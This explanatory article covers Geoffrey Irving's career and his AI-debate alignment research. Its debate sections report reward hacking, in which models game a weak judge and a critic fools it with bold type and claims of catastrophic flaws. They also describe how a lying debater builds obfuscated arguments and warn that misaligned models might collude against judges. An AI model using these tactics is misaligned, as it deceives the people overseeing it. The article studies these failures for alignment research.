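# Geoffrey Irving's career in AI safety and his changing views, from Google Brain to the UK AI Security Institute and after

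## Irving's career from Google Brain to Resolution

Geoffrey Irving is a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. He ran safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, spent two years at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and in June 2026 co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Resolution works on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Irving's best-known idea is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge.

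| Years | Organisation | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | Google Brain | Co-lead of N2Formal (neural theorem proving) |
| 2017–2019 | OpenAI | Lead of the Reflection Team |
| 2019–2023 | DeepMind | Lead of the Scalable Alignment Team |
| 2024–2026 | AISI | Research director, then chief scientist |
| 2026– | Resolution | Co-founder and chief scientist |

Many of these dates come from Irving's own recollection, and three points need checking against other records: the year he joined OpenAI, whether he ever worked for AISI's predecessor, and when he became chief scientist.

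### Physics, proofs and a failed start-up

Irving has a doctorate in computer science from Stanford, according to *Geoffrey Irving*, a short biography from the AI safety nonprofit LawZero. He said in a June 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the subject was computational physics. He worked on physics and geometry at Pixar, the effects studio Weta Digital, D. E. Shaw Research and Otherlab, and has screen credits on *Ratatouille*, *WALL•E*, *Up* and *Tintin*.

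None of this was machine learning, which he avoided for years. In *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast from his time at AISI, he recalled leaving his undergraduate degree with a bias against statistics. He preferred fields where he could write down the equations and know that they held.

Around 2013 two things changed his mind. Neural networks were starting to work and looked likely to keep improving, and the exact fields turned out to need heuristics as well as rules. In theorem proving by computer, the rules of logic determine whether each step is valid, so a machine can check a finished proof with certainty. But an unfinished proof can continue in a huge number of valid ways, and the rules don't determine which of them lead to a complete proof. Mathematicians choose by experience and taste. Irving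 concluded that a machine would need some equivalent, a "heuristic picking between the various options", and that anyone designing programming tools for people had much the same problem.

His alignment work also pairs a fallible guess with a trustworthy check. He traces debate to complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work a problem takes, and specifically to the question of how someone can check a computation that only a party with far more resources could run.

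In 2014, Irving made his first attempt at machine learning, a start-up with Martin Wicke to build autocorrect for computer code. Wellfound's recruitment profile *Geoffrey Irving* lists the company as Eddy Systems. They knew computer science, physics and geometry but, as he put it, not really machine learning. After a year without success, they joined Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, largely to learn the subject.

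### Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind

Irving started at Google Brain in 2015 and co-led N2Formal, a team that trained neural networks to prove theorems. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he already knew of the case for AI safety but saw no good way to work on the problem. He chose instead to work on the related problem of making the world's software more secure by proving it correct, using machine learning to find the proofs.

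He became one at OpenAI. "I arrived at OpenAI in 2017", he told 80,000 Hours. The automatic transcript of the Cognitive Revolution episode gives 2015, but that must be a slip of the tongue or a transcription error, because a few sentences earlier in the same answer he said he arrived at Google Brain in 2015 and worked on theorem proving there in 2015 and 2016. The podcast's producers also warn that the transcript may contain errors.

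At OpenAI he led the Reflection Team, which worked on language model alignment and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). Two ideas from that period recur throughout his later work.

The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Typically, people compare pairs of outputs, a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the original model then trains to score well on those predictions. Resolution's launch announcement credits Irving with "an important early role" in establishing RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind. Resolution is describing its own founder, but the modest wording fits what he told 80,000 Hours. He said that Paul Christiano was already sketching alignment schemes built on language when Irving arrived, and that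 Christiano and Alec Radford tried RLHF on language models that summer but failed to make it work.

RLHF is limited by its need for raters who can tell a good output from a bad one. A model that becomes more capable than its raters can get high ratings for work that only looks right. Scalable oversight means supervising AI on work people cannot check unaided, usually with help from AI. Debate is one method for doing this.

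No public source gives an exact date for Irving's move to DeepMind, but 2019 is a safe inference. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher*, a news report from February 2024, puts his time at OpenAI at two years. Irving also recalls promising to write a document for Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI colleague and now chief executive of Anthropic, arguing that language is enough to get to AGI. He recalls finally writing it in early 2019.

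At DeepMind, Irving led the Scalable Alignment Team. Ian Hogarth (2024), AISI's chair, called it DeepMind's "AGI-focused safety team" in the institute's *third progress report*. Irving described his role more narrowly in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, writing that he led *some* of the company's technical AGI safety work. While at DeepMind, he also collaborated with social scientists in governance, ethics and psychology. His earlier paper with Amanda Askell, *AI safety needs social scientists*, had argued for their involvement in the field. His work at DeepMind also extended beyond safety. According to Resolution, he led teams that built the company's first large language models, and around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a model trained mainly to answer factual questions without saying anything offensive.

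### The AI Security Institute

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small unit that the UK government set up in 2023 to build its own expertise on advanced AI. In November of that year, around the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, ministers made the Taskforce a longer-term body, the AI Safety Institute. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It describes itself as a research organisation within the government's science department, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading AI models before and after release, briefs policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and does and funds research on reducing AI's risks.

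In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, the institute's then director and its chief technology officer, described three kinds of tests of AI models: automated sets of questions, probing by experts for dangerous abilities, and trials that measure whether a novice with an AI model gets further on a harmful task. They said explicitly that the results are not safety certificates. Staff had evaluated 16 models by then. A year later, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that the total was over 30.

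Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that the three main catastrophic risks on AISI's list were biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. It is the risk most closely related to alignment, and Irving found that the people he advised disagreed about it most.

Companies give AISI access to their models voluntarily. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, but two years later it still had no power to demand access to a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the "lack of statutory powers for model access" among the gaps in British regulation. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026)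 also said that the institute relies on the goodwill of the companies it tests.

Events in the autumn of 2026, after Irving had left, showed that this arrangement was fragile and that access depended on Washington as well as on the companies. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would let AISI test its new models, with Anthropic declining for the second time in a month. By October, according to press reports summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the White House had dropped a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models.

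In *Reflections on AISI*, a farewell post on his website, Irving wrote that he left DeepMind in December 2023 to join AISI and officially started in April 2024. He spent the months between on family travel, walks around London and a formal-proof project about interval arithmetic. Hogarth announced the appointment on 5 February 2024. UKTN's report of the announcement still described Irving as working at DeepMind, which may have been because he was on notice or because the biography was out of date.

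Irving did not work for the Taskforce. AISI had already replaced it when he accepted the job, and an anecdote from Hogarth shows that he had not worked there in its first months either. When Hogarth and a colleague were first hiring for the Taskforce in July 2023, a potential recruit doubted that they would "ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving".

Irving was most likely promoted to chief scientist between late May and the end of 2024, and almost certainly before mid-February 2025. In his farewell post, he describes his roles as "Research Director and then Chief Scientist" but doesn't date the change. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from 20 May 2024, still lists him as a research director. In his essay *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that he had taken a government job "this year", which dates the text to 2024, and the line under the title introduces him as "Our Chief Scientist".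 Someone could have updated that line later, but it also contains the name AI Safety Institute, which the organisation dropped in February 2025.

At AISI, Irving at first spent most of his time on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, for example, and Irving's concerned loss of control. He helped start a Safety Case Team soon after he arrived, and AISI later split it into several teams. In *Reflections on AISI* he estimated that his technical advising began as 80% safety cases and 20% everything else, and ended as 20% alignment and 80% advice to most of the institute's research teams. In his first days, colleagues also asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, in which 16 AI companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their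 models, and he travelled to the Seoul summit with the British delegation.

The AI Security Institute's Alignment Team ran the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. When the institute announced the first 60 grants, it said the fund had £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The fund had received more than 800 applications from 42 countries.

### Resolution

Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he would move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, start a nonprofit for alignment research and stay on as an adviser to the institute. The nonprofit's launch post, *Sequent* (2026), published on 10 June, still listed him as AISI's chief scientist. In the 80,000 Hours interview, which Reed recorded on 29 June, Irving spoke of the institute as a former employer.

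The founders changed the name Sequent two weeks after that first post because a friend and former colleague had launched a formal verification start-up with the same name about a month earlier. Resolution says its new name refers to both an algorithm for generating proofs in first-order logic and a technique in geometry for turning a shape with singular points into a smooth one. Irving still said "Sequent" by mistake in the interview on 29 June.

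Resolution's founders came from two existing groups. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau were with Irving on AISI's Alignment Team. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. The theory is a mathematical account of how neural networks learn and generalise, and Murfet had given up a tenured post in mathematics to work on it. Resolution plans to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, most of them in Berkeley and some working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. A handful of research directors, all reporting to Irving, will choose what to work on and hire their own people.

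The founders say they want "higher confidence" in alignment before anyone trains a superintelligence. They expect any single line of research to fail, so they are running many at once, with an emphasis on theory and on automation by AI, in the hope that at least one works.

In the launch post, the founders set out to raise between $100 million and $150 million. In the week of 10 July, they announced $160 million from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (Pirate Wires, 2026). It is the funder's largest AI safety grant to date, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Resolution describes a base of $108 million, which includes a small budget for grants to other researchers, and a further $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. The base alone falls within the founders' original target. They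 write that confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation, so talks must have begun before the public launch.

The money will pay for computing and for salaries well above the nonprofit norm, though Resolution plans no large training runs. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the initial research areas were learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, the "personas" that models pick up in training, agent foundations and philosophy. The agent foundations group, which studies the abstract theory of how reasoning agents behave, including how they reason about themselves, had joined by about September. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* says that the team's members did not endorse everything else Resolution was doing by joining, but gives the writer's best guess that Resolution would avoid automation research that might make AI more capable in general.

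## Supervising stronger AI by debate

Since proposing debate in 2018, Irving has stayed confident that AI models will criticise each other's work as part of their training. He has become less sure that anyone knows a set of rules under which the honest side reliably wins.

### The 2018 game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way past RLHF's dependence on raters who can judge the work. They wanted to train AI agents on a game:

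1. Two agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that said the most true and useful things.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The agents learn by debating each other. After training, developers can skip the debate and use only the opening answer, since training against an opponent should have taught the agents to open with answers that survive attack.

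Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a given setting, but they had a theoretical reason for hope. Their argument replaces the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The questions H can decide then depend on who advises it.

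| Help for the judge | The answer is yes if | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts the question | P |
| One adviser | some statement x makes H accept | NP |
| Two opposed advisers, one statement each | some x makes H accept, whatever y the opponent replies | Σ₂P |
| Two opposed advisers, many turns | the first adviser can win against every line of replies | PSPACE |

NP contains problems like sudoku, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most complexity theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

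Counting primes is an example of how the second adviser helps the judge. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below a billion. The judge can't test a billion numbers. But Alice must also give the count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too. Bob points to a wrong count, Alice splits that half again, and after about thirty rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check the addition and test that number.

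Bob can only do this if he knows the right count for each range. In the theorem he does, because the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real models don't, and this causes the most persistent problem with debate. More recently, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) has criticised the analogy. It grants that a judge could certify answers to PSPACE problems this way but argues that the theory should centre on learning. A judge may be able to recognise a right answer without training ever producing a model that finds it.

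The 2018 paper had one machine experiment. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four. Then two debaters who could see the whole image each named a digit, one truthfully and one not, and took turns revealing pixels. Accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four. Part of the gain came from the judge choosing between two digits instead of ten. When it could choose any of the ten, and every mistake counted as a win for the liar, accuracy was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. That is still an improvement over random pixels, but the debaters were search programs that couldn't lie about a pixel, so the result is weak evidence about arguments in words.

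### Physics questions and the obfuscated argument

To test arguments in words, Irving hired Beth Barnes to run debates between people at OpenAI. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the work of late 2019, when Irving was one of the four main researchers. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, counterintuitive problems. One problem is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges without the debaters' expertise to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They set the target high because, in theory, honesty has a systematic advantage, which should show up without elaborate statistics.

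The early debates failed, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. So the team repeatedly looked for the trick that had let the liar win and changed the rules to stop it. Liars dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points, so the team split debates into rounds, each about a single disputed claim from the round before. Liars then made vague statements and settled later on whichever meaning suited them. To stop this, the team added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment of the original statement, with no knowledge of the later debate. Nobody can copy a human, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could stand in. When liars combined true claims into a misleading whole, the team added a rule that let the honest side dispute the implication itself.

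The team found no rule to fix one flaw. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* in 2020 that a liar can often build an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false. A judge who checks ten steps at random finds the false one 1% of the time, and would have to check 900 to find it 90% of the time. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and the liar can reply that an opponent who really knew of a mistake would point to it.

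Barnes and Christiano describe a way to construct such arguments. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of the two is false, but nobody who is unsure about A can tell which. Splitting each of these in the same way gives four steps with one falsehood among them, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 steps.

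The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because a correct explanation of a hard question can be just as long, and a single error could also invalidate it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that the original hope had been "overly optimistic". They wrote that if the debaters have realistic computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with some randomness allowed in the checking. This limit removes most of what the second adviser had added to the analogy.

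They also noted that Irving and others had pointed out years before that in some debates, the best play takes too much computation for either side to find. The physics debates then showed that a liar could often create such a situation deliberately, in ordinary language. Irving told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that he hadn't fully understood obfuscated arguments until "a couple of years ago". He seems to have known of the weakness long before he understood its extent.

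### Parts of a debate system at DeepMind

In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, a 2022 podcast interview, Irving told Filan, "I still haven't implemented the full system, basically". His team at DeepMind had built parts that a debate system would need but had yet to run long debates over many rounds.

One part of this work was red teaming, which means searching for ways to make a system misbehave. A language model wrote up to a million questions for a second model, and a classifier flagged the answers that looked false or offensive. Many false alarms were acceptable because people would check the flagged answers. Another part was GopherCite, a model that backed its answers with quotations from sources. A debate has to end in facts the judge can check, and because few facts are already known to everyone, quotations give the judge more facts to check.

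Irving had also changed his mind about the judge, who stayed silent until the end in the 2018 design. He now thought that "the human needs to talk", to ask questions and to reveal misunderstandings while the debaters could still correct them. Filan worried that this would help a debater manipulate the judge. Irving answered that he wouldn't feel safe with a malicious debater whose only handicap was a poor model of the human. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes an experiment in which the judge could talk and the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. Debate helped in this experiment, but earlier tests on the same set of questions, with only one or two turns and a silent judge, had found no significant gain.

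### Two newer protocols

In his theoretical work, Irving then turned to debaters with limited computing power. In 2023 he, Jonah Brown-Cohen and a DeepMind colleague proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which the debaters and the judge must all be efficient. In its simplest form, one debater, Alice, writes out her whole computation in steps that a person could check. The other, Bob, points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find the error by redoing the computation, so he needs no more computing power than Alice.

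This fails when the written-out version is too long to produce. Brown-Cohen's follow-up, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), explains that this can happen even when a model reached its answer quickly, because it may have used shortcuts that a person can't check directly. The debaters then have to break the problem into parts and explore only some of them, so the problem of obfuscated arguments returns.

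In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same group, Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the 1,000-step argument above, Bob can give every step a probability of 99.9%. Alice doesn't know which step is false either, so she can't single out a bad estimate, and on average she gains almost nothing by lying. The proof shows that Bob can find good enough estimates with computing power comparable to Alice's.

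But some honest arguments lose too. If Alice is telling the truth and all 1,000 of her steps must hold, Bob can lower his probability estimate for each step by a tenth of a percentage point and deny the conclusion, and none of his estimates is wrong enough to expose him. The protocol therefore assumes stability, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. Arguments with many independent pieces of evidence can meet this condition, while long chains of reasoning often can't. Without stability, a prover still gains nothing by lying, but an honest prover may be unable to win.

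Barnes admired the mathematics but objected on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, that the result shouldn't change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. Her original problem was how to tell long, fragile, honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, and the new protocol excludes both. She seems right to me about what the theorem covers, but how much that matters depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody knows.

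Readers also asked what would happen if human judges were systematically biased. Irving called this "a big issue", because a protocol that faithfully amplifies human judgement also amplifies its mistakes. He agreed with Barnes that later experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. He also stated a second assumption, that the debaters have similar abilities, so that "B knows what A knows". One way to arrange this is to use the same model on both sides and let Bob see Alice's reasoning. The guarantee fails if Alice is a much stronger model than Bob.

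In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first full test of the debate protocol with trained language models, using long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory but still describe the outcome as "incentive misalignment".

### Lyndon Johnson and the matched opponent

In *Lessons from Lyndon Johnson*, an undated post on his website, Irving uses a story from Robert Caro's biography of the American president to show what goes wrong when a debater has no equally matched opponent. As Senate majority leader in the 1950s, Johnson had a lot of control over when votes took place. During debate on a minimum-wage bill, senators who thought the vote was an hour away left the floor. Johnson noticed that the bill's strongest opponents were all out of the room and called the vote at once. Every senator played by the same rules, but the game was in effect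 easier for Johnson because he knew more and moved faster.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that a second Lyndon Johnson on the other side would have told everyone what the first was doing, and the Senate could have changed the rule. He gave the same answer about Robert Moses, the New York official who slipped clauses into bills to give himself power and relied on legislators not noticing until the bills had passed. Developers can give AI agents equal resources and speed. They may also be able to inspect what the agents are thinking, which no senator could do with Johnson.

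He now draws a narrower lesson. In the post, he found it hopeful that even such a lopsided game had pushed Johnson towards good ends, like affordable housing. In 2026 he wouldn't say whether Johnson had done more good than harm, and argued only that the Senate was a badly designed game and people could design a better one.

The analogy fits some kinds of cheating better than others. Johnson knew exactly what his trick was, so a rival with the same knowledge could have exposed it. But a debater who makes an obfuscated argument doesn't know where the error is, and a rival with the same knowledge doesn't either. A rival might also cooperate with the cheater instead of exposing the trick. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that models which are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, so they propose starting debate training before models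 become misaligned.

### Debate in 2026

Irving told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that "we don't have a good solution" to obfuscated arguments, which he thinks could affect any form of scalable oversight, not just debate. He also said that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial exchange, whereas people can argue for hours. He therefore thinks experiments with today's models don't yet test the case that matters.

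Experiments published since then have found more mixed results from extra turns. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling many answers and keeping those that did best with a weak judge. Adding a critic generally made the chosen answers more accurate. Letting the first model reply to the critic helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that one opening critique did as well as a longer debate. These debates were all short, so they can't show whether dozens of turns would work, but they give little sign that current models benefit from longer debates.

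The most encouraging result came in August from Google DeepMind, where Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained one model to solve competition mathematics problems and another to attack its solutions, with a language model as judge. Without the critic, the solver learned reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. The judge's scores kept rising while true accuracy peaked and then fell. With the critic, accuracy levelled off above that peak, closing about 45% of the gap to a model trained on the correct answers. But the critic also hacked the judge, using bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws. The researchers had to limit the length of its visible output because accuracy collapsed in early runs without a limit.

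People may make better judges than weak models do. One concern in the 2018 paper was that judges would believe whatever they already wanted to hear. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on unfamiliar scientific topics, with about half the judges starting from a false general belief. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser arguing for one answer brought no improvement. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Even with debate, human judges were far short of the 90% that OpenAI's team had wanted in 2019.

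None of these experiments was designed to provoke obfuscated arguments, and the tricks the DeepMind critic learned were much cruder. Irving hasn't given up on the approach. When 80,000 Hours asked which alignment technique he would bet on, he named scalable oversight combined with work on personas and on how models learn, hoping that each would fill gaps in the others.

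## Where safety research should be done: companies, government or independent groups

Testing debate in natural language takes a strong language model, and for most of Irving's career only a few companies had one. He worked at such companies for eight years, then urged other safety researchers to consider government, and now argues for independent groups as well. He still sees a use for all three, but he believes that far less of the important work has to happen inside a company than he did when he worked at one.

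### Inside the companies

In *Safety at OpenAI*, slides for an April talk, Irving (2019) described the company as divided into capabilities, safety and policy, with technical safety research done alongside the people building the models. The policy team was meant to encourage trust between AI companies and between governments, and to prevent adversarial races, because "policy wins build more space for technical safety to work".

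He had practical reasons to be there. He told Filan in 2022 that he, Christiano and Amodei had begun with thought experiments and toy mathematical models, and then needed to try their ideas in real language to see what would go wrong. Artificial settings can hide such problems. Summarisation, for example, was less self-contained than it looked when Irving's team picked it, expecting that a judge would need only the article and the summary. A good summary may explain jargon that the article leaves undefined, or convert a sum into another currency, which takes facts from outside the article. This was one reason DeepMind built GopherCite, a model that quoted sources and let people ask about whatever they wanted.

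Filan asked whether such work was so close to ordinary capabilities research that it might make the problem worse. Irving mostly agreed that it might. A method that gets good work out of a model with only a weak human signal makes the model more useful, whatever its inventor's motive. But he argued that the same method helps people oversee systems that are getting stronger, so the net effect is what matters. He split the problem into getting a model to explain itself honestly at all, and making its explanations checkable when the full reasons are too long for anyone to read. He worked mainly on the second part, where the capability gains are, because he didn't believe the first would be enough alone. To do this work, he accepted some risk of bringing AGI forward.

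Irving did not estimate the net effect, which would be hard to do. By 2024 he was less comfortable relying on the arguments for doing safety work in companies. In his essay on joining AISI, he wrote that these arguments were correct in many cases, but that he had "found them uneasy to live in day to day". He added that it was a personal relief to do work he was confident was good overall.

He also wrote that most people at AI companies mean well, but that the market constantly pushes them to put speed ahead of caution. In 2024 he told Perrigo of *TIME* that even companies that want to put safety first "are not in a position where that's easy to do".

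A safety researcher in a company also has to trust the people who run it, and people who had worked at OpenAI disagreed in public about whether its leaders deserved that trust. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Irving, by then at DeepMind, criticised Altman in a thread that drew on his time at OpenAI. Voss, an engineer he had hired onto an OpenAI alignment team in 2019, replied that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had earned her trust "over and over and over again" (Voss 2023). She felt safe speaking openly to them and chose to stay. OpenAI reinstated Altman within days.

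The following May, Fortune (2024) reported on an interview with Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed Altman. Toner alleged that he had on multiple occasions given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. Voss and Toner could both be right, since a chief executive can be much more open with engineers than with directors. If Toner is right, though, a safety researcher's good relations with management are poor evidence that the company's safeguards work. Irving left DeepMind a month after his thread, and his essay on the move doesn't mention OpenAI's board.

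### Inside government

Irving explained the move in a thread in May 2024 and at greater length in the essay. His first reason was that safety research was too slow relative to AI progress. He was hopeful that many approaches could work in principle, but each still had conceptual or experimental milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it. Researchers had known about many of these gaps for years. If the approaches are sound and the problem is lack of time, someone should work on getting more time. Governments can help by bringing risks into the open and making it easier for competitors to coordinate.

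The second reason was that very few people were doing technical work close to policy. All safety work was short of staff, he wrote, but this area was shorter still, especially of senior researchers. He had asked a lot of people about the decision, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice, though this is only modest evidence because he chose whom to ask. In 2019, at OpenAI, he had valued policy for the room it gave technical research, but the essay described his work at AISI as "technical work motivated by policy".

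After two years in the job, he told 80,000 Hours that government had three advantages. AISI is close to policymakers and to national security agencies, which hold some of the knowledge needed to assess the risks. Governments also sometimes listen only to other governments. He said AISI could take its own findings to another country along with results from METR and Apollo, two independent groups that evaluate AI models, and officials there paid more attention than if METR and Apollo had gone to them directly.

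He had to work out much of the job for himself. Before he joined, he asked what he would do there if other staff were already handling evaluations. Someone replied, "What do you think?", so he filled the whiteboard with topics. He later wrote safety cases for models ranging from those too weak to cause severe harm to those strong enough for misalignment to be a concern.

In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving explained that the Safety Case Team later became several teams because the right kind of oversight depends on how far a risk has already appeared. With biological misuse, companies agree on the details of the threat and have deployed defences, so AISI can concentrate on breaking them. Loss of control was harder, because people disagreed about whether the threat was plausible. When AISI began its research on AI control, which tries to limit the harm a misaligned model could do, no company had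 deployed such defences, so one team of researchers had to simulate them while another attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors as defences of this kind.

His advice widened from safety cases to most of the institute's research, covering topics from the statistics of evaluations to the likely course of AI. It is hard to tell from outside how much of this advice changed policy. Two visible cases are the Seoul commitments, whose technical wording he checked in his first days, and AISI's test results for Anthropic's Mythos model, which he says the British and other governments took up widely. He says there is a lot more behind the scenes, but his word is the only evidence readers have for this.

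Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that people in the British government and elsewhere had pushed back on concerns about loss of control, and that AISI was studying what drives strange behaviour in models partly to give them better evidence. On the institute's lack of legal powers, he told Perrigo in 2024 only that "there may be future developments on the regulatory side", and that pressure on companies to share information was appropriate.

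Bureaucracy seems to have been a smaller problem than outsiders expect. Irving found that AISI was slightly less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he arrived, mainly because it was small, and that it became a bit more bureaucratic as it grew.

### Should safety researchers leave the companies?

80,000 Hours asked Irving whether the many worried researchers at AI companies were wrong to be there. He said that "on the margin they are in fact wrong" and that many of them should join governments. He argued that companies already employ a lot of safety researchers, so one more adds less there than in a government or nonprofit that has few. He thinks researchers resist this because they see themselves as the only person pursuing a particular agenda. He said they should "blur" that self-image and think of themselves as people with broad knowledge who could advise on many things. The company would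 probably pick up some of the work they left behind.

He applies the claim only to the next person to move. He said it would probably be bad if every safety researcher left the companies at once. AISI hires talented junior people far more easily than senior ones, which supports his claim, because an experienced researcher who joins can improve the work of a whole group.

Irving accepts that some research goes most smoothly inside a company, which is one reason to stay at one. This includes anything that needs reinforcement learning at full scale or complete access to the internals of the newest models. If a problem shows up only in those models, the hundredth researcher with access might achieve more than the tenth without it, so comparing the number of researchers in each place isn't enough. Methods also have to reach the companies to make any difference, and Resolution admits that no nonprofit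 working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies build models at the largest scale.

Irving's argument is also in some tension with his view, stated elsewhere, that company safety teams have crowded into too few approaches, most of them experimental. If he is right, a company would easily replace someone who worked on a popular approach, but it might drop an unusual agenda as soon as the one person pursuing it left. His argument is therefore strong for the researcher on a popular approach and much weaker for the one with an unusual agenda, who is the person he tells to stop feeling special. That researcher might still do better elsewhere, but because the agenda would get more support there, rather than because the company would continue it.

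### Independent groups

Irving left AISI for family reasons, not because he had lost faith in government. He told 80,000 Hours that his partner was better off back in the United States, and that London and the Bay Area are the two places where he can do his work. In his farewell post he called AISI his favourite job to date and invited experienced researchers to succeed him. He had written in 2024 that risky actions are easier to avoid when there are plenty of safe and beneficial alternatives, and that AISI could help create them. He thought the range of alternatives had shrunk for a while and then recently "expanded enormously", which made him more optimistic about working in government.

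He did take back an older view about research. He recalled that when he left DeepMind, he thought he was setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy, because most of the safety work he would have wanted to do fitted better in a company. "This was a bad take!" he wrote. He now sees much more scope for independent research and "uncharitably" blames his earlier view on his "AI lab blinders". Companies are the best place for some research, so people who work in them easily come to think of it as the important research. Shared culture and some groupthink then further narrow the range of research they consider.

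His statements from 2024 partly support this memory. He told Perrigo that there had been too little progress on safety, so he needed "to work on coordination instead", which sounds as if he was putting research aside. But in the essay he had already described safety cases as research, so he may have moved away from research less completely than he remembers.

Irving announced this change of mind just as he was starting a nonprofit, and a sceptic could point out that he tends to see the merits of whichever kind of organisation he is in or about to join. But he had been acting on the new view for some time. When AISI launched the Alignment Project, its fund for outside researchers, on 1 August 2025 with more than £15 million, Irving argued that the field needed more independent ideas and expertise. After he and the Alignment Team had reviewed the applications, he wrote on Bluesky that about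 100 of the more than 800 were very promising and that the fund was £13–17 million short. This is decent evidence that people outside the companies had ideas worth funding, though it doesn't show whether those ideas work.

The experience also complicated the choice between government and independence. In the farewell post, Irving wrote that some of AISI's work is good because it happens inside a government, and some because AISI is "an independent research org full of talented people". A nonprofit could also offer independence and talented colleagues, but not a position inside government.

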